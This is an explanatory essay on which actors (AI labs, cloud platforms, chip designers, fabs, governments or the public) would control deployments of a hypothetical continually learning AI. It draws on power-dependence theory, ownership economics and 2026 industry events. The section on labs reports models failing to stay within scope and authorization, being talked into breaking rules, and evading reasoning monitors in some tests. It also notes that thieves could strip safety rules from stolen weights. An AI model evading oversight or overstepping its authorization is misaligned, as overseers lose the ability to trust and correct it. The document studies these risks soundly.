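# Who would control AI deployments after a breakthrough: labs, governments, platform companies, chip designers, fabs or the public

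## The question and the scenario behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can act only while somebody runs them on computers, which depends on several groups. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable models. Platform companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon own large data centres and many of the channels through which products reach users. Chip designers, above all Nvidia, design the processors, and factories, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, make them. Governments write the laws that these firms must follow and can enforce those laws. Members of the public buy and use AI products, and they vote. If someone invented a much more powerful and general kind of AI, these groups would want different things from it, and it is far from obvious whose wishes the deployed systems would carry out.

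*could fabs own ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a definite question (a fab is a factory that makes chips, and by extension the company that runs it). If such a system exists, who will have majority control of its deployments one year after its invention, and who will have it after ten years? A deployment is a copy of the system, or a group of copies, that somebody has put to work. In the post, control means deciding directly what the running system does, so a company that hosts the system under a contract for uptime and privacy does not control it unless the company can break the contract.

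The answer matters for catastrophic risk because a sufficiently capable AI would give its controller means that no private group has now. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that labs that achieve superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or devise new weapons to seize power. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields, and Segal stresses that it may not arrive. If it did, his warning would apply equally to a ministry or chip company that directed most of the copies. Spreading control widely has its own danger, since more people could then do great harm and no single party could stop them all.

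### The assumed algorithm

The author calls the imagined invention a "general online optimal scalable algorithm". Each adjective shapes the contest for control.

"General" means one design can do any kind of task. An owner of chips could switch them from writing advertisements to planning a military campaign without buying a different product.

"Online" here means learning from each new piece of experience as it arrives, with no separate training stage beforehand. A copy working in a hospital would get better at hospital work by doing it.

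"Scalable" means that more chips give more intelligence, with returns that do not diminish too much. The author does not define "too much", but the value of having more chips than a rival depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that ability grows as the number of chips raised to some power. If the power is 0.9, an actor with ten times the chips of a rival has about eight times the ability. If it is 0.2, the actor has only about 1.6 times the ability, and the rival can nearly keep up. The scenario assumes something closer to the first case, so the quantity of hardware matters a lot.

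"Optimal" means that nobody can improve the design by more than a few factors, presumably a small multiple such as two or five. This limits the advantage a lab can gain from talent. If a lab makes its version three times as efficient, a rival with the original version and ten times the chips is still ahead. But if two actors have equal hardware, that threefold gain could decide which one is ahead.

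The author remarks that human beings fit the description, except that they are biological. The comparison suggests that a general system that learns as it runs is possible. It gives less support to indefinite scaling, since nobody can enlarge a brain by adding parts.

Today's AI differs from the scenario most plainly in how it learns. A lab trains a model and then freezes its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is retrieving notes from a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and it cannot learn from its mistakes the way a person does. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main technical obstacle as catastrophic forgetting, in which an update that improves performance on a new task can disturb the parts of the model that supported earlier ones. Researchers frequently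 put continual learning first when they list what AI still lacks for general intelligence, according to the forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. The scenario's other assumptions are doubtful too. Many lab leaders expect scaling to keep improving models, as Segal reports, but other researchers are more sceptical, and labs still compete by looking for better designs.

The gap in learning is narrowing, at least in research. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates some of a language model's weights while the model runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on weight updates during deployment and takes their growth as a sign that the division between training and running is dissolving. The results so far are modest. In a preprint of November 2026, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own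 weights, and its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The newspaper found no independent replication. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported in December that the models businesses use still do not learn continuously. Mark Girolami, a co-founder of the start-up in that article, thinks this is mainly due to how people design and deploy the systems, and not necessarily to a basic limit of the models.

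### A secret or a leak, one year or ten

If the inventors keep the algorithm secret, the author thinks the lab could plausibly keep control against everyone except governments. The post therefore spends most of its length on the leaked-method scenario, in which everyone learns the basic idea. Such a leak would hurt the lab more than it would today, when a rival who learns the method still has to pay for a long training run before it has anything to sell. With an algorithm that learns on the job, anyone with the idea and enough chips could start a system and let it improve in use. The lab would keep whatever its own copies had already learned, which might be a large head start after one year and a small one after ten.

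Different assets would also matter at the two dates. The most advanced fabs take years to build, according to OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. A year after the invention, the parties would therefore mostly be competing for the AI chips already in use and whatever existing factories could make in those twelve months. Ten years is long enough to build new factories. It is also long enough for today's hardware to lose most of its value, because designers release new AI chips every one or two years and these can quickly make older ones redundant. A party that owned many chips at the start but could obtain no more would look strong after one year and weak after ten.

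The post names six candidates, each with a short reason:

- The general public, because it has the most of most things. The author treats this as the default.
- An AI lab, because it starts out in control.
- A platform company, because it stands between the AI and the attention and money of customers.
- A government, because it commands the military.
- A chip designer such as Nvidia, because it gets its own hardware at a discount of 80% and can refuse to sell to others or shut them out of its data centres.
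- A fab such as TSMC, because it gets its own products at a discount of 50–75%.

The discounts are the author's own unsourced figures. The OECD puts Nvidia's gross margin above 70%, which allows a rough check on the 80% discount. A firm with a 70% margin spends about 30 cents to make what it sells for a dollar, so 80% is somewhat high but roughly right. The list leaves out the individuals who run these organisations and the AI system itself, which might not do as its owner asks.

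The author calls these "very rough thoughts" and disclaims any expertise. The author compares the candidates in several ways, of which the most important seems to be whether others could replace or coerce them. The author therefore leans towards fabs, since nobody else can make chips, but adds that rival fabs might compete their advantage away or find nothing good to do with so much AI, and ends with "I have no idea who would win". The post is most useful for its question and its definitions.

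### From chip to action

To see what each candidate holds, it helps to follow the physical chain from a chip's design to an AI system's action.

The chain starts with design, where thousands of engineers spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip's architecture and layout. An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units, which were originally developed for video games and perform many calculations at once. Estimates cited by the OECD give Nvidia over 80% of the market for graphics processing units used in AI. Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning it designs and sells chips but pays other firms to manufacture them.

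A fab then produces the design in silicon. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (AI chips) were made with its technologies. Fabs have their own suppliers, including the Dutch firm ASML, the only company to have brought to market the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. After fabrication, the chips are cut, packaged and tested.

The finished chips go to data centres, where operators connect them in large numbers and supply power and cooling. Some operators use the machines themselves, and many rent them out. A lab trains a model by running a learning algorithm over a vast body of data, in its own data centre or a rented one. Training produces the model's weights, which are a computer file. Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file.

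To deploy the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and starts as many copies as the hardware can run. The operator gives the copies standing instructions, and users add requests. Suppose a freight company rents an AI agent to book lorries. The agent's bookings depend on its weights, the operator's instructions, the dispatcher's request and the accounts it is allowed to use. Anyone who can change one of these has some influence over what the agent does, and someone who can replace the weights and instructions at will controls it.

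One organisation often plays several of these roles, as Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. A cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres and develops models, so "platform company" describes only some of the resources it could use in a dispute over control. The paper's network of about 9,700 organisations, extracted from over 13,000 public documents, is better evidence of who depends on whom than of who would win such a dispute. It also misses private deals and is densest around the large model developers from which the search began.

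An algorithm that learned as it ran would change the chain at the point where training ends and use begins. Today a lab can test a file and know that every customer runs the same one. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that the benchmark reports, safety reviews and sign-offs for a released model all refer to one exact set of numbers, so a model that changes after release loses its certification. Copies that learned in different places would also diverge, so whoever ran a copy would hold its only up-to-date version, and the original developer would hold an old one. Holding the current version would not guarantee control over its behaviour. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an operator can delete a harmful document from a store of notes, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from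 the weights.

### Control, the power to refuse, and profit

Many parties along this chain have the power to refuse, meaning that they could stop an AI system or prevent it from running but could not tell it what to do. ASML could decline to sell a machine, and a power company could cut off a data centre, but neither would gain control over what any copy of the system does. Segal describes the same power on a larger scale when he warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over tax or regulation.

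The host in the post's definition has promised its customer uptime and privacy. If it breaks the uptime promise, the system stops, which is only a refusal. If it breaks the privacy promise, it may be able to change the weights and instructions, which would give it control. The post doesn't specify whether "able to break the contract" means only having the technical means to interfere, or also being able to survive the consequences. A host with the technical means may still hold back because a court would ruin it or its other customers would leave. Hosts already control a great deal of AI on the purely technical reading, but much less if they must also survive the consequences. How much less depends on how strong the courts are and how easily customers can move.

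A supplier might refuse to deliver unless the AI serves its ends, and a customer with no alternative might agree. But the customer still gives the AI its orders, and may stop giving the orders it agreed to once it finds another supplier or builds up a stock. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, shows how unsettled such relations are. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal notes that the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran at the time. He concludes that whether firms or the state should govern AI remains an open question.

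A firm could collect most of the money from AI while having little control over what the AI does. Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for the previous three years of TSMC's entire capital spending, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Yet Nvidia relies on other companies to make its chips, and selling a chip does not entitle it to choose what tasks the AI on that chip performs. To turn its profits into control, Nvidia would have to keep chips for itself and run its own copies of the AI, giving up the sales.

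## How the candidates are compared: five criteria

The LessWrong post compares the candidates on five criteria: how quickly each would spot the opening and act, whether it would have a use for large amounts of AI, how many resources it could commit once the contest was in the open, whether it could push out the others, and whether anyone could replace or coerce it. Nvidia, for example, would keep its chips and run its own AI on them only if it noticed the opportunity in time, had work for the AI to do and could manage without its customers' money.

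The candidates are compared on five criteria: awareness, agility, purpose, resources and irreplaceability. Awareness and agility are separate because an organisation can see an opportunity and still be too slow to take it. Pushing out others is not a criterion because an actor does this with advantages it already has.

### What to look for in each candidate

An actor has awareness if it would recognise the importance of the leaked method soon after the leak. The best available sign is how quickly it changed its hiring and spending after earlier advances in AI. The labs would do well on this criterion, since their researchers study rival methods as part of the job. A town council that buys its software through a contractor might not hear of the method until someone tried to sell it a related product.

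Agility is how quickly an actor can go from a decision to running copies, measured by how long its last large deployment took. A cloud company with a working data centre could probably load a new program onto its chips within days, while a newcomer with plenty of money might wait years for electricity. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes parts of West London where a cluster of data centres has helped use up the grid's capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there learned they might not get a connection until 2037. The grid served applicants in order of arrival, so a new data centre would have joined the same queue.

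Purpose means having enough work of one's own for a large amount of AI. An outsider can estimate an organisation's purpose from the share of its computers that it uses itself rather than renting out. The US military has purpose because it runs logistics, intelligence and planning across the world. TSMC seems to lack it outside its own factories. Purpose affects control because an owner with no work for its machines will probably rent them out, and the tenant then decides what they do. A lack of purpose may be the easiest weakness to fix, because the owner could ask a general AI to suggest profitable uses, such as trading shares or designing drugs.

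Resources are the chips, electricity, staff and money that an actor can commit before the deadline in question. The most useful single measure is the number of AI chips it could have running by then. Money alone is a poor guide. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, but the plan depended on permission for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips in China, according to a news report in the dataset of Cen and colleagues. Large cloud companies are strong on this criterion. Universities are weak, because a computer science department might understand the leaked algorithm quickly but have very few chips to run it on. Marciniak cites research showing that purely academic teams are losing ground in fields that need a lot of computing.

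Irreplaceability depends on how badly the others would fare without the actor and how hard they would find it to coerce. We estimate how long the others would need to restore what the actor supplied if it closed tomorrow, and we consider whether anyone could force it to stay open and obey. ASML would be extremely hard to replace because nobody else sells the machines that print the finest circuits, but the Dutch government could still put pressure on it. The companies that build finished chips into cards and computers, such as Asus and Gigabyte, seem easy to replace.

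An actor can push others out by outspending them, which takes resources, or by cutting them off from something they need, which takes irreplaceability. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, describes how the owners of chips and data centres can do this to the businesses that depend on them. They can favour their own products, require customers to take a second product to get the one they want, or enter their customers' line of business. Marciniak points out that a cloud company can also reserve scarce processors for itself and build its own model into software that people already use. A lab that rented from such a company might be served last during a shortage. The LessWrong post describes an extreme hypothetical in which fabs build data centres and force everyone else to rent. An actor that shut others out but left its own chips idle would only be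 using its power to refuse.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The post's author thinks irreplaceability matters most, and a theory from sociology helps explain why it might. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argues that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). B's dependence grows with how much B wants something that A can provide or withhold, and shrinks as it becomes easier for B to get the same thing elsewhere, counting the cost of switching. Emerson defines power as the resistance A could overcome by making a demand, so A may have a great deal of power that it never uses.

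Nvidia depends heavily on TSMC because it badly wants advanced chips, and when *An Antimonopoly Approach* appeared, Samsung was the only other company making chips of similar size and power. TSMC also depends on Nvidia for orders, but less so if other designers would buy the same factory time. Each firm therefore has power over the other, and TSMC's advantage is the amount by which Nvidia's dependence exceeds its own.

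Emerson argues that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so saying that someone "has power" means little until we know over whom. He also observes that power relations often don't form a single ranking. A fab might have power over a chip designer, the designer over a government that needs its chips, and the government over the fab. Ranking all the candidates in one list could therefore mislead, and comparing them in pairs is safer.

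Dependence also changes, because the weaker side has reasons to reduce it. Emerson derives four ways in which an unequal relation can become more equal. For a chip designer that depends on a fab, they would be roughly these:

- The designer wants the fab's product less, for instance because it has learned to get more work out of older chips.
- The designer finds another source, perhaps by paying Samsung or Intel to expand.
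- The designer makes the fab value the relationship more. Emerson mentions prestige, which costs little to give, as well as money.
- The designers unite, so that the fab can no longer play one off against another.

Chip designers could agree to bargain together within weeks, if competition law allowed it, but a new fab takes years to build, so a fab is harder to replace over one year than over ten. It is uncertain how far Emerson's theory applies to giant companies, because he drew mainly on research into small groups. In the two experiments he reports, people conformed more when they had more invested in a group and less when other groups accepted them. He meant the theory to cover larger organisations too, but these results do not show that it does.

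### Who profits from an invention that is easy to copy

Inventors often lose the profits from their inventions to other firms. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece explains this by "complementary assets", such as the factories, distribution networks and repair services that turn an invention into a product people can use. If patents or secrecy protect an invention, the inventor has time to build these assets or hire them on good terms. If anyone can copy it, the owners of the assets can demand most of the profit, because the invention is no longer scarce. Teece thinks they could conceivably take all of it in the rare case where they have an airtight monopoly.

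His example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect is an algorithm, the simplex method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. The leaked method in the LessWrong scenario would be just as hard to protect.

Teece's main case is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. The British firm EMI invented it and launched it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use the complicated machine, and EMI was slow to see how much this mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a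 takeover the same year. The case supports Teece's argument, but it doesn't separate the effect of competitors' advantages from that of regulation. In 1977 the US government began to require approval for hospitals' purchases of expensive equipment, which severely cut the market.

Teece argues that complementary assets matter less while firms are still competing over the basic design. Once a dominant design emerges, firms compete on price and volume, and access to those assets becomes critical. For most products, reaching a dominant design takes years of trial and error. The scenario's algorithm is close to optimal from the start, so little would be left to discover about the design, and competition for chips could begin almost at once.

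It is less clear that chips are the right kind of asset. Teece expects little advantage from generic assets, such as the equipment used to make running shoes, because anyone can acquire them. AI chips look generic in that the same chip can run many different models. But Teece also singles out bottlenecks, meaning assets in fixed supply. Chips would be a bottleneck while fabs could not meet demand, and chip owners' advantage would last about as long. Teece notes that an inventor may be able to buy up scarce capacity before announcing the invention. A lab that feared a leak could do the same if it had the money.

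### Who decides when the contract is silent

Teece's subject is profit. The economists Grossman and Hart (1986) come closer to control in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They start from the fact that no contract covers every situation, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open about a machine or a building. Grossman and Hart call this the residual right of control, and they virtually define ownership as having it.

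They illustrate this with a publisher who orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract does not mention another run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens. In their model, the two sides can still strike a deal, and the extra copies are printed whoever owns the press. But ownership affects who gets the money, since a printer who owns the press can threaten to refuse. It also affects what people do beforehand, because a publisher who expects the printer to take much of the gain has less reason to put effort into the book.

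An algorithm that learned as it ran would create many situations that contracts didn't cover. Suppose a bank rents chips for an AI that assesses loans, and after six months the AI has also become good at predicting share prices. The contract doesn't cover skills that the AI picks up in use, and the data centre wants to copy the new weights and run them for itself. If the bank owns the weights, it can object. If nobody settled who owns weights that change every day, the data centre already has the chips and the file, and it has a decent argument for using them. It could then take control without breaking any contract, whereas the LessWrong post considers only hosts that break one.

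In Grossman and Hart's theory, an owner has only the rights that no government or other party has taken by force, so the theory applies where courts and police protect property. The evidence for it is moderate. Antràs surveys the theory's influence on the study of international trade in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global* and describes the empirical work as suggestive.

### The glove game

A simple game gives a way to measure the value of being scarce. Some players have a left glove and others have a right glove. In *Applied cooperative game theory*, Wiese (2010) sets the worth of any group of players at the number of pairs it can make.

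The gloves in the example can be replaced with one fab and two interchangeable chip designers, A and B. The fab and either designer can together produce a value of 1, and adding the second designer doesn't increase it. Any group that lacks the fab or has no designer produces nothing.

The Shapley value is a standard rule for dividing such gains. It imagines the players arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each player the average of what it adds on arrival. The encyclopedia article *Shapley value* solves the glove version in this way. Three players can arrive in six orders:

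| Order of arrival | Who completes the first working pair |
|---|---|
| Fab, A, B | A |
| Fab, B, A | B |
| A, fab, B | Fab |
| A, B, fab | Fab |
| B, fab, A | Fab |
| B, A, fab | Fab |

Whoever completes the pair adds 1, and the other two add 0. The fab completes it in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each designer completes it once and gets 1/6. If there are two interchangeable fabs and one designer, the same table applies with the roles swapped, so the designer gets 2/3 and each fab gets 1/6. The fab's machines are equally good in both cases, so its share differs only because of how many others can do its job and how many can do its customers' job.

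In this game, the designers would also gain by uniting, as in Emerson's fourth method. If A and B bargain as one, only two players remain. Each completes the pair in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2, and the designers' combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Real competition might leave rivals with less than their Shapley values. Suppose the fab has promised A a share of 1/6 and B nothing. B could offer to do the same work for 1/12, and the fab would gain by switching. A could then undercut B, and so on until the designers were working for almost nothing. The only division that no group could improve on by making its own deal gives the whole value to the fab. With two fabs and one designer, the designer gets everything, so rivalry among fabs could greatly reduce their share.

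These results depend on the players being fully interchangeable. A second fab with a tenth of the capacity could not take over the whole job, so it would weaken the first fab much less than the game implies. The game also leaves out force, since no player can seize the factory.

Its most important limit here is that it divides gains but does not determine who instructs the AI. A fab that gets two thirds of the value might take it in cash, while the chip designers' customers decide what every copy of the AI does.

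### What a map of the supply network adds

Theory cannot establish who depends on whom. The supply network built by Cen and colleagues offers some data, but it is easy to read too much into it. They began with 36 developers of large models and ran Google searches about each for every month since November 2022. A language model then read the documents and extracted relationships, such as one firm supplying another or investing in it. The resulting network has roughly 9,700 actors, or 4,520 with stricter filtering. When the researchers checked 50 random relationships by hand, they found 45 correct in every respect and one with the wrong status, and could not check the other four. The links in the network therefore seem fairly reliable, and the bigger worry is what it leaves out.

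Google has the most connections, with 1,345, followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). But the fifteen most connected organisations were all among the 36 the search started from. TSMC was not one of the 36, and it is not in the top fifteen. The researchers searched in English and from San Francisco, so they probably missed many suppliers in Taiwan and China.

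A different measure, SpringRank, places suppliers above the organisations they supply. TSMC ranks first among actors with enough recorded links, a more impressive result because the search did not start from it. Groq, Crusoe and GMI Cloud rank next, but they are smaller suppliers of chips or computing that customers could surely replace more easily than TSMC, so being near the start of the chain does not make a supplier irreplaceable. The United States, its federal agencies and its military rank near the bottom because they mostly buy AI from others. They have many uses for AI, and a government can also coerce its suppliers, a power that a network of supply contracts does not capture.

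To find chokepoints, the researchers sorted the network into clusters of organisations with many neighbours in common, then counted each organisation's neighbours in other clusters. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic lead overall. In computing hardware, Nvidia leads with 165 such neighbours, AMD has 48, TSMC is only eighth with 27, and ASML is not in the top ten. Firms with many partners score highest by this method. TSMC's importance comes from a few customers that could hardly manage without it, and each of those relationships counts the same whether it covers a thousand chips or a million. Measuring dependence in Emerson's sense would require knowing how much each customer wants the product and how soon it could find another source.

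The network is better evidence of concentration. In computing hardware, the data include 740 firms, but relationships are as concentrated as if about 18 equal firms shared them all. The researchers expect that revenue figures would show even more concentration.

### Whether one strength can make up for another weakness

An actor can buy some of what it lacks. In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French lab Mistral AI, according to documents in Cen and colleagues' dataset. It received about 11% of the company and a seat on a committee that advises on strategy. The investment should help ASML notice a breakthrough early, but it doesn't let ASML control Mistral's models.

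Money is less useful for making up lost time. General Electric overcame a late start in CT scanners because it had the right assets, but it took three years to begin taking orders and about five to overtake EMI. At that pace, the inventor would still be ahead after one year and far behind after ten. Followers can be much faster. Teece recounts that when the small drinks company Royal Crown introduced canned cola and diet cola, Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately, and Royal Crown gained no significant advantage. The cola case may be the better guide to what would happen after a leak, because General Electric had to develop its own scanner, whereas a cloud company would already have the method and the chips.

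Unlike scanners and soft drinks, however, copies of the new algorithm would improve through use, so every month of delay could leave a follower further behind. Whether existing assets or early experience would matter more depends on how fast the algorithm learns and how quickly its improvement slows down, and the scenario specifies neither.

Some weaknesses cannot be offset. An actor that has no chips and cannot get any will control no deployments, however early it noticed the algorithm. Adding up scores on the five criteria would therefore be misleading, because a university with top scores for awareness and purpose would look like a plausible candidate even if it had nowhere to run the AI.

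A candidate that is hard to replace can partly make up for being slow to act. TSMC could ignore the algorithm for six months and still decide who received the chips it made in the seventh, but it could not take back chips already in other people's data centres. Its power over the other candidates would grow as new chips replaced old ones, until someone else learned to make them.

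## AI labs: holding the method and the weights

On the day of the breakthrough, the AI lab that made it would control every deployment, because nobody else would have a copy. How long that lasted would depend on what others could learn or steal, how much the lab could improve its own version in the meantime, and whether it could keep directing copies that worked for paying customers. Labs already have some experience with this last problem.

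### How a lab directs its models

A lab shapes a model's behaviour mainly through training. Pre-training on a vast amount of text gives the model its general abilities. The lab then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. It also uses people's ratings of the model's answers to make the kinds they prefer more likely. For example, if the lab rewards refusals to write malicious software, the model will usually refuse such requests.

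Training also teaches the model whose instructions count for more. OpenAI calls this ranking a chain of command. The lab's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, and then the requests of the person using the product. Anthropic uses a similar order. If an airline tells its booking assistant to discuss only flights, the assistant will politely refuse to help a passenger with a tax return, because the airline's instructions outrank the passenger's. But if the airline told the assistant to trick passengers into revealing their passwords, the assistant should refuse, because the lab's rule against fraud outranks the airline's instructions.

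In everyday use, the lab's rules mostly forbid things, and the airline and its passengers choose the tasks. But a lab that hosts its own model could do much more, because it can replace the weights overnight and change every customer's copies with a single update. A fab has no comparable way to change an AI once its chips have left the factory. The lab's contracts and reputation limit how it uses this power. If it secretly retrained the airline's assistant to serve the lab's interests and was caught, it could expect to be sued and to lose many customers to competitors.

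Models learn the ranking in training, so they can fail to follow it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it was easier in early tests to persuade to break its rules than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted its refusals in response. Training does sometimes help. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without refusing more harmless ones.

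Labs supervise their models from outside. Before OpenAI let its own staff use GPT-6.2 Astra more widely, it built Control Room, a system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Labs also read the reasoning that models write down before acting, though this method may be becoming less useful. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, but thezvi thinks monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now.

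An algorithm that learned as it ran would make the ranking harder to maintain. The airline's assistant would learn every day from the airline's staff and passengers, who could reward it for ignoring the lab's rules, perhaps without meaning to. The lab would have to keep correcting the copies, which it could do only where it still had access to their weights.

### Who may use what

A lab can also sell different customers different levels of the same capability. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it withheld the advanced cyber functions from ordinary users, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes this as an Astra model built to allow vulnerability research. OpenAI let only vetted security teams use its most capable cyber model,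 according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, and two weeks later it put models with comparable capabilities on general sale.

PYMNTS probably goes too far in concluding that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on GPT-6.2 so much that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The ability is in the weights, but OpenAI's restrictions limit how much of it customers can use. Verified specialists may get more, since OpenAI is expanding Daybreak, a programme that gives them less restricted tools, according to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

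A lab with the scenario's algorithm could use the same technique far beyond security, selling bookkeeping to everyone while keeping chip design or military planning for itself and a few allies. This would work only while customers could not get another version elsewhere.

### The attempt to cut off Cursor

A dispute in the second half of 2026 tested how much a lab gains from being able to withdraw its models. Cursor, an OpenAI customer, lets developers write code with AI models from several labs. On 14 August, SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February and was a rival of OpenAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together.

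OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then, including the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) cites a lack of trust, because after Musk bought Twitter, it had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

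The threat was milder than it sounded. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, so the existing models would keep running for almost eleven weeks. After that, developers could have bought access directly from OpenAI and used it inside Cursor (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic, a competitor, said it would add computing power for its Claude models in Cursor (The Star, 2026, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*).

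The deadline came on 12 November, and OpenAI extended it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the program and added Astra. SpaceX had just renamed the program Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* mentions stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

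It is unclear why OpenAI changed its mind. The company credits technical progress by the two teams. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a tenant for its data centres.

In Emerson's terms, Cursor did not depend much on OpenAI because it could get similar models elsewhere, while OpenAI depended somewhat on Cursor to reach paying developers. A lab whose AI had no close substitute would be in a far stronger position, and the law might not protect its customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

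Even a successful cut-off would only have stopped OpenAI's own models from writing code in Cursor. OpenAI had no way to control what code SpaceX's model Grok wrote there.

### Leaks of the idea, the working method and the weights

The LessWrong post supposes that "the basic idea" of the algorithm leaks. More than the idea could leak from a lab, and what else leaks would greatly affect who could run a copy and when.

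A research paper could describe the idea behind a breakthrough, but the working method also includes the code, the data preparation, and the staff's knowledge of what goes wrong when the system runs on many thousands of chips. Someone with only the idea would still have to reinvent the rest. The weights are the result of all this work, and someone who has them can run the model without understanding it.

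A lab that publishes a breakthrough can lose its lead, as Google did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers developed the transformer and published it in 2017. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) recounts that OpenAI was the first to bet on large language models, and that their rapid rise surprised both of Google's AI groups. Google had chips, data and money to fall back on, which an independent lab might not have, and by November 2024 its best model ranked second in a widely used comparison. Korinek and Vipra also note that most labs shared their findings about model design freely until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that fierce competition has since ended the custom.

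The working method spreads mostly when people leave one lab to join or start another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, another lab, as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra observe that new labs often have to hire from the market leaders, and pay extra to do so. The extra pay can be worth it, as xAI had a model in the top three 17 months after its founding. By November 2024, 20 months after OpenAI released the original GPT-4, sixteen labs had produced better models. Imitators of the scenario's algorithm could skip the long training run and might need less time.

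A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model a large number of prompts and training another model to imitate its answers. The rival never sees the weights and still needs its own model and chips. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to Benzinga. His testimony doesn't establish how much Grok gained from it.

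OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in GPT-6.2. It can't remove the risk altogether while it sells access, because a rival could train on the same answers that customers pay for. A lab with the scenario's algorithm would face the same problem more acutely. It could keep its AI to itself and give up the income, or sell the AI's work and let rivals learn from it.

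Losing the weights would be worse than losing the method. A thief with enough chips could start running copies the same day, use fine-tuning to remove the lab's rules, and make the model put his instructions above all others. The lab could not recall the file. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. Llama was well below the best models of the time, so the leak is better evidence of how fast weights can spread than of how well a lab would guard its most valuable model.

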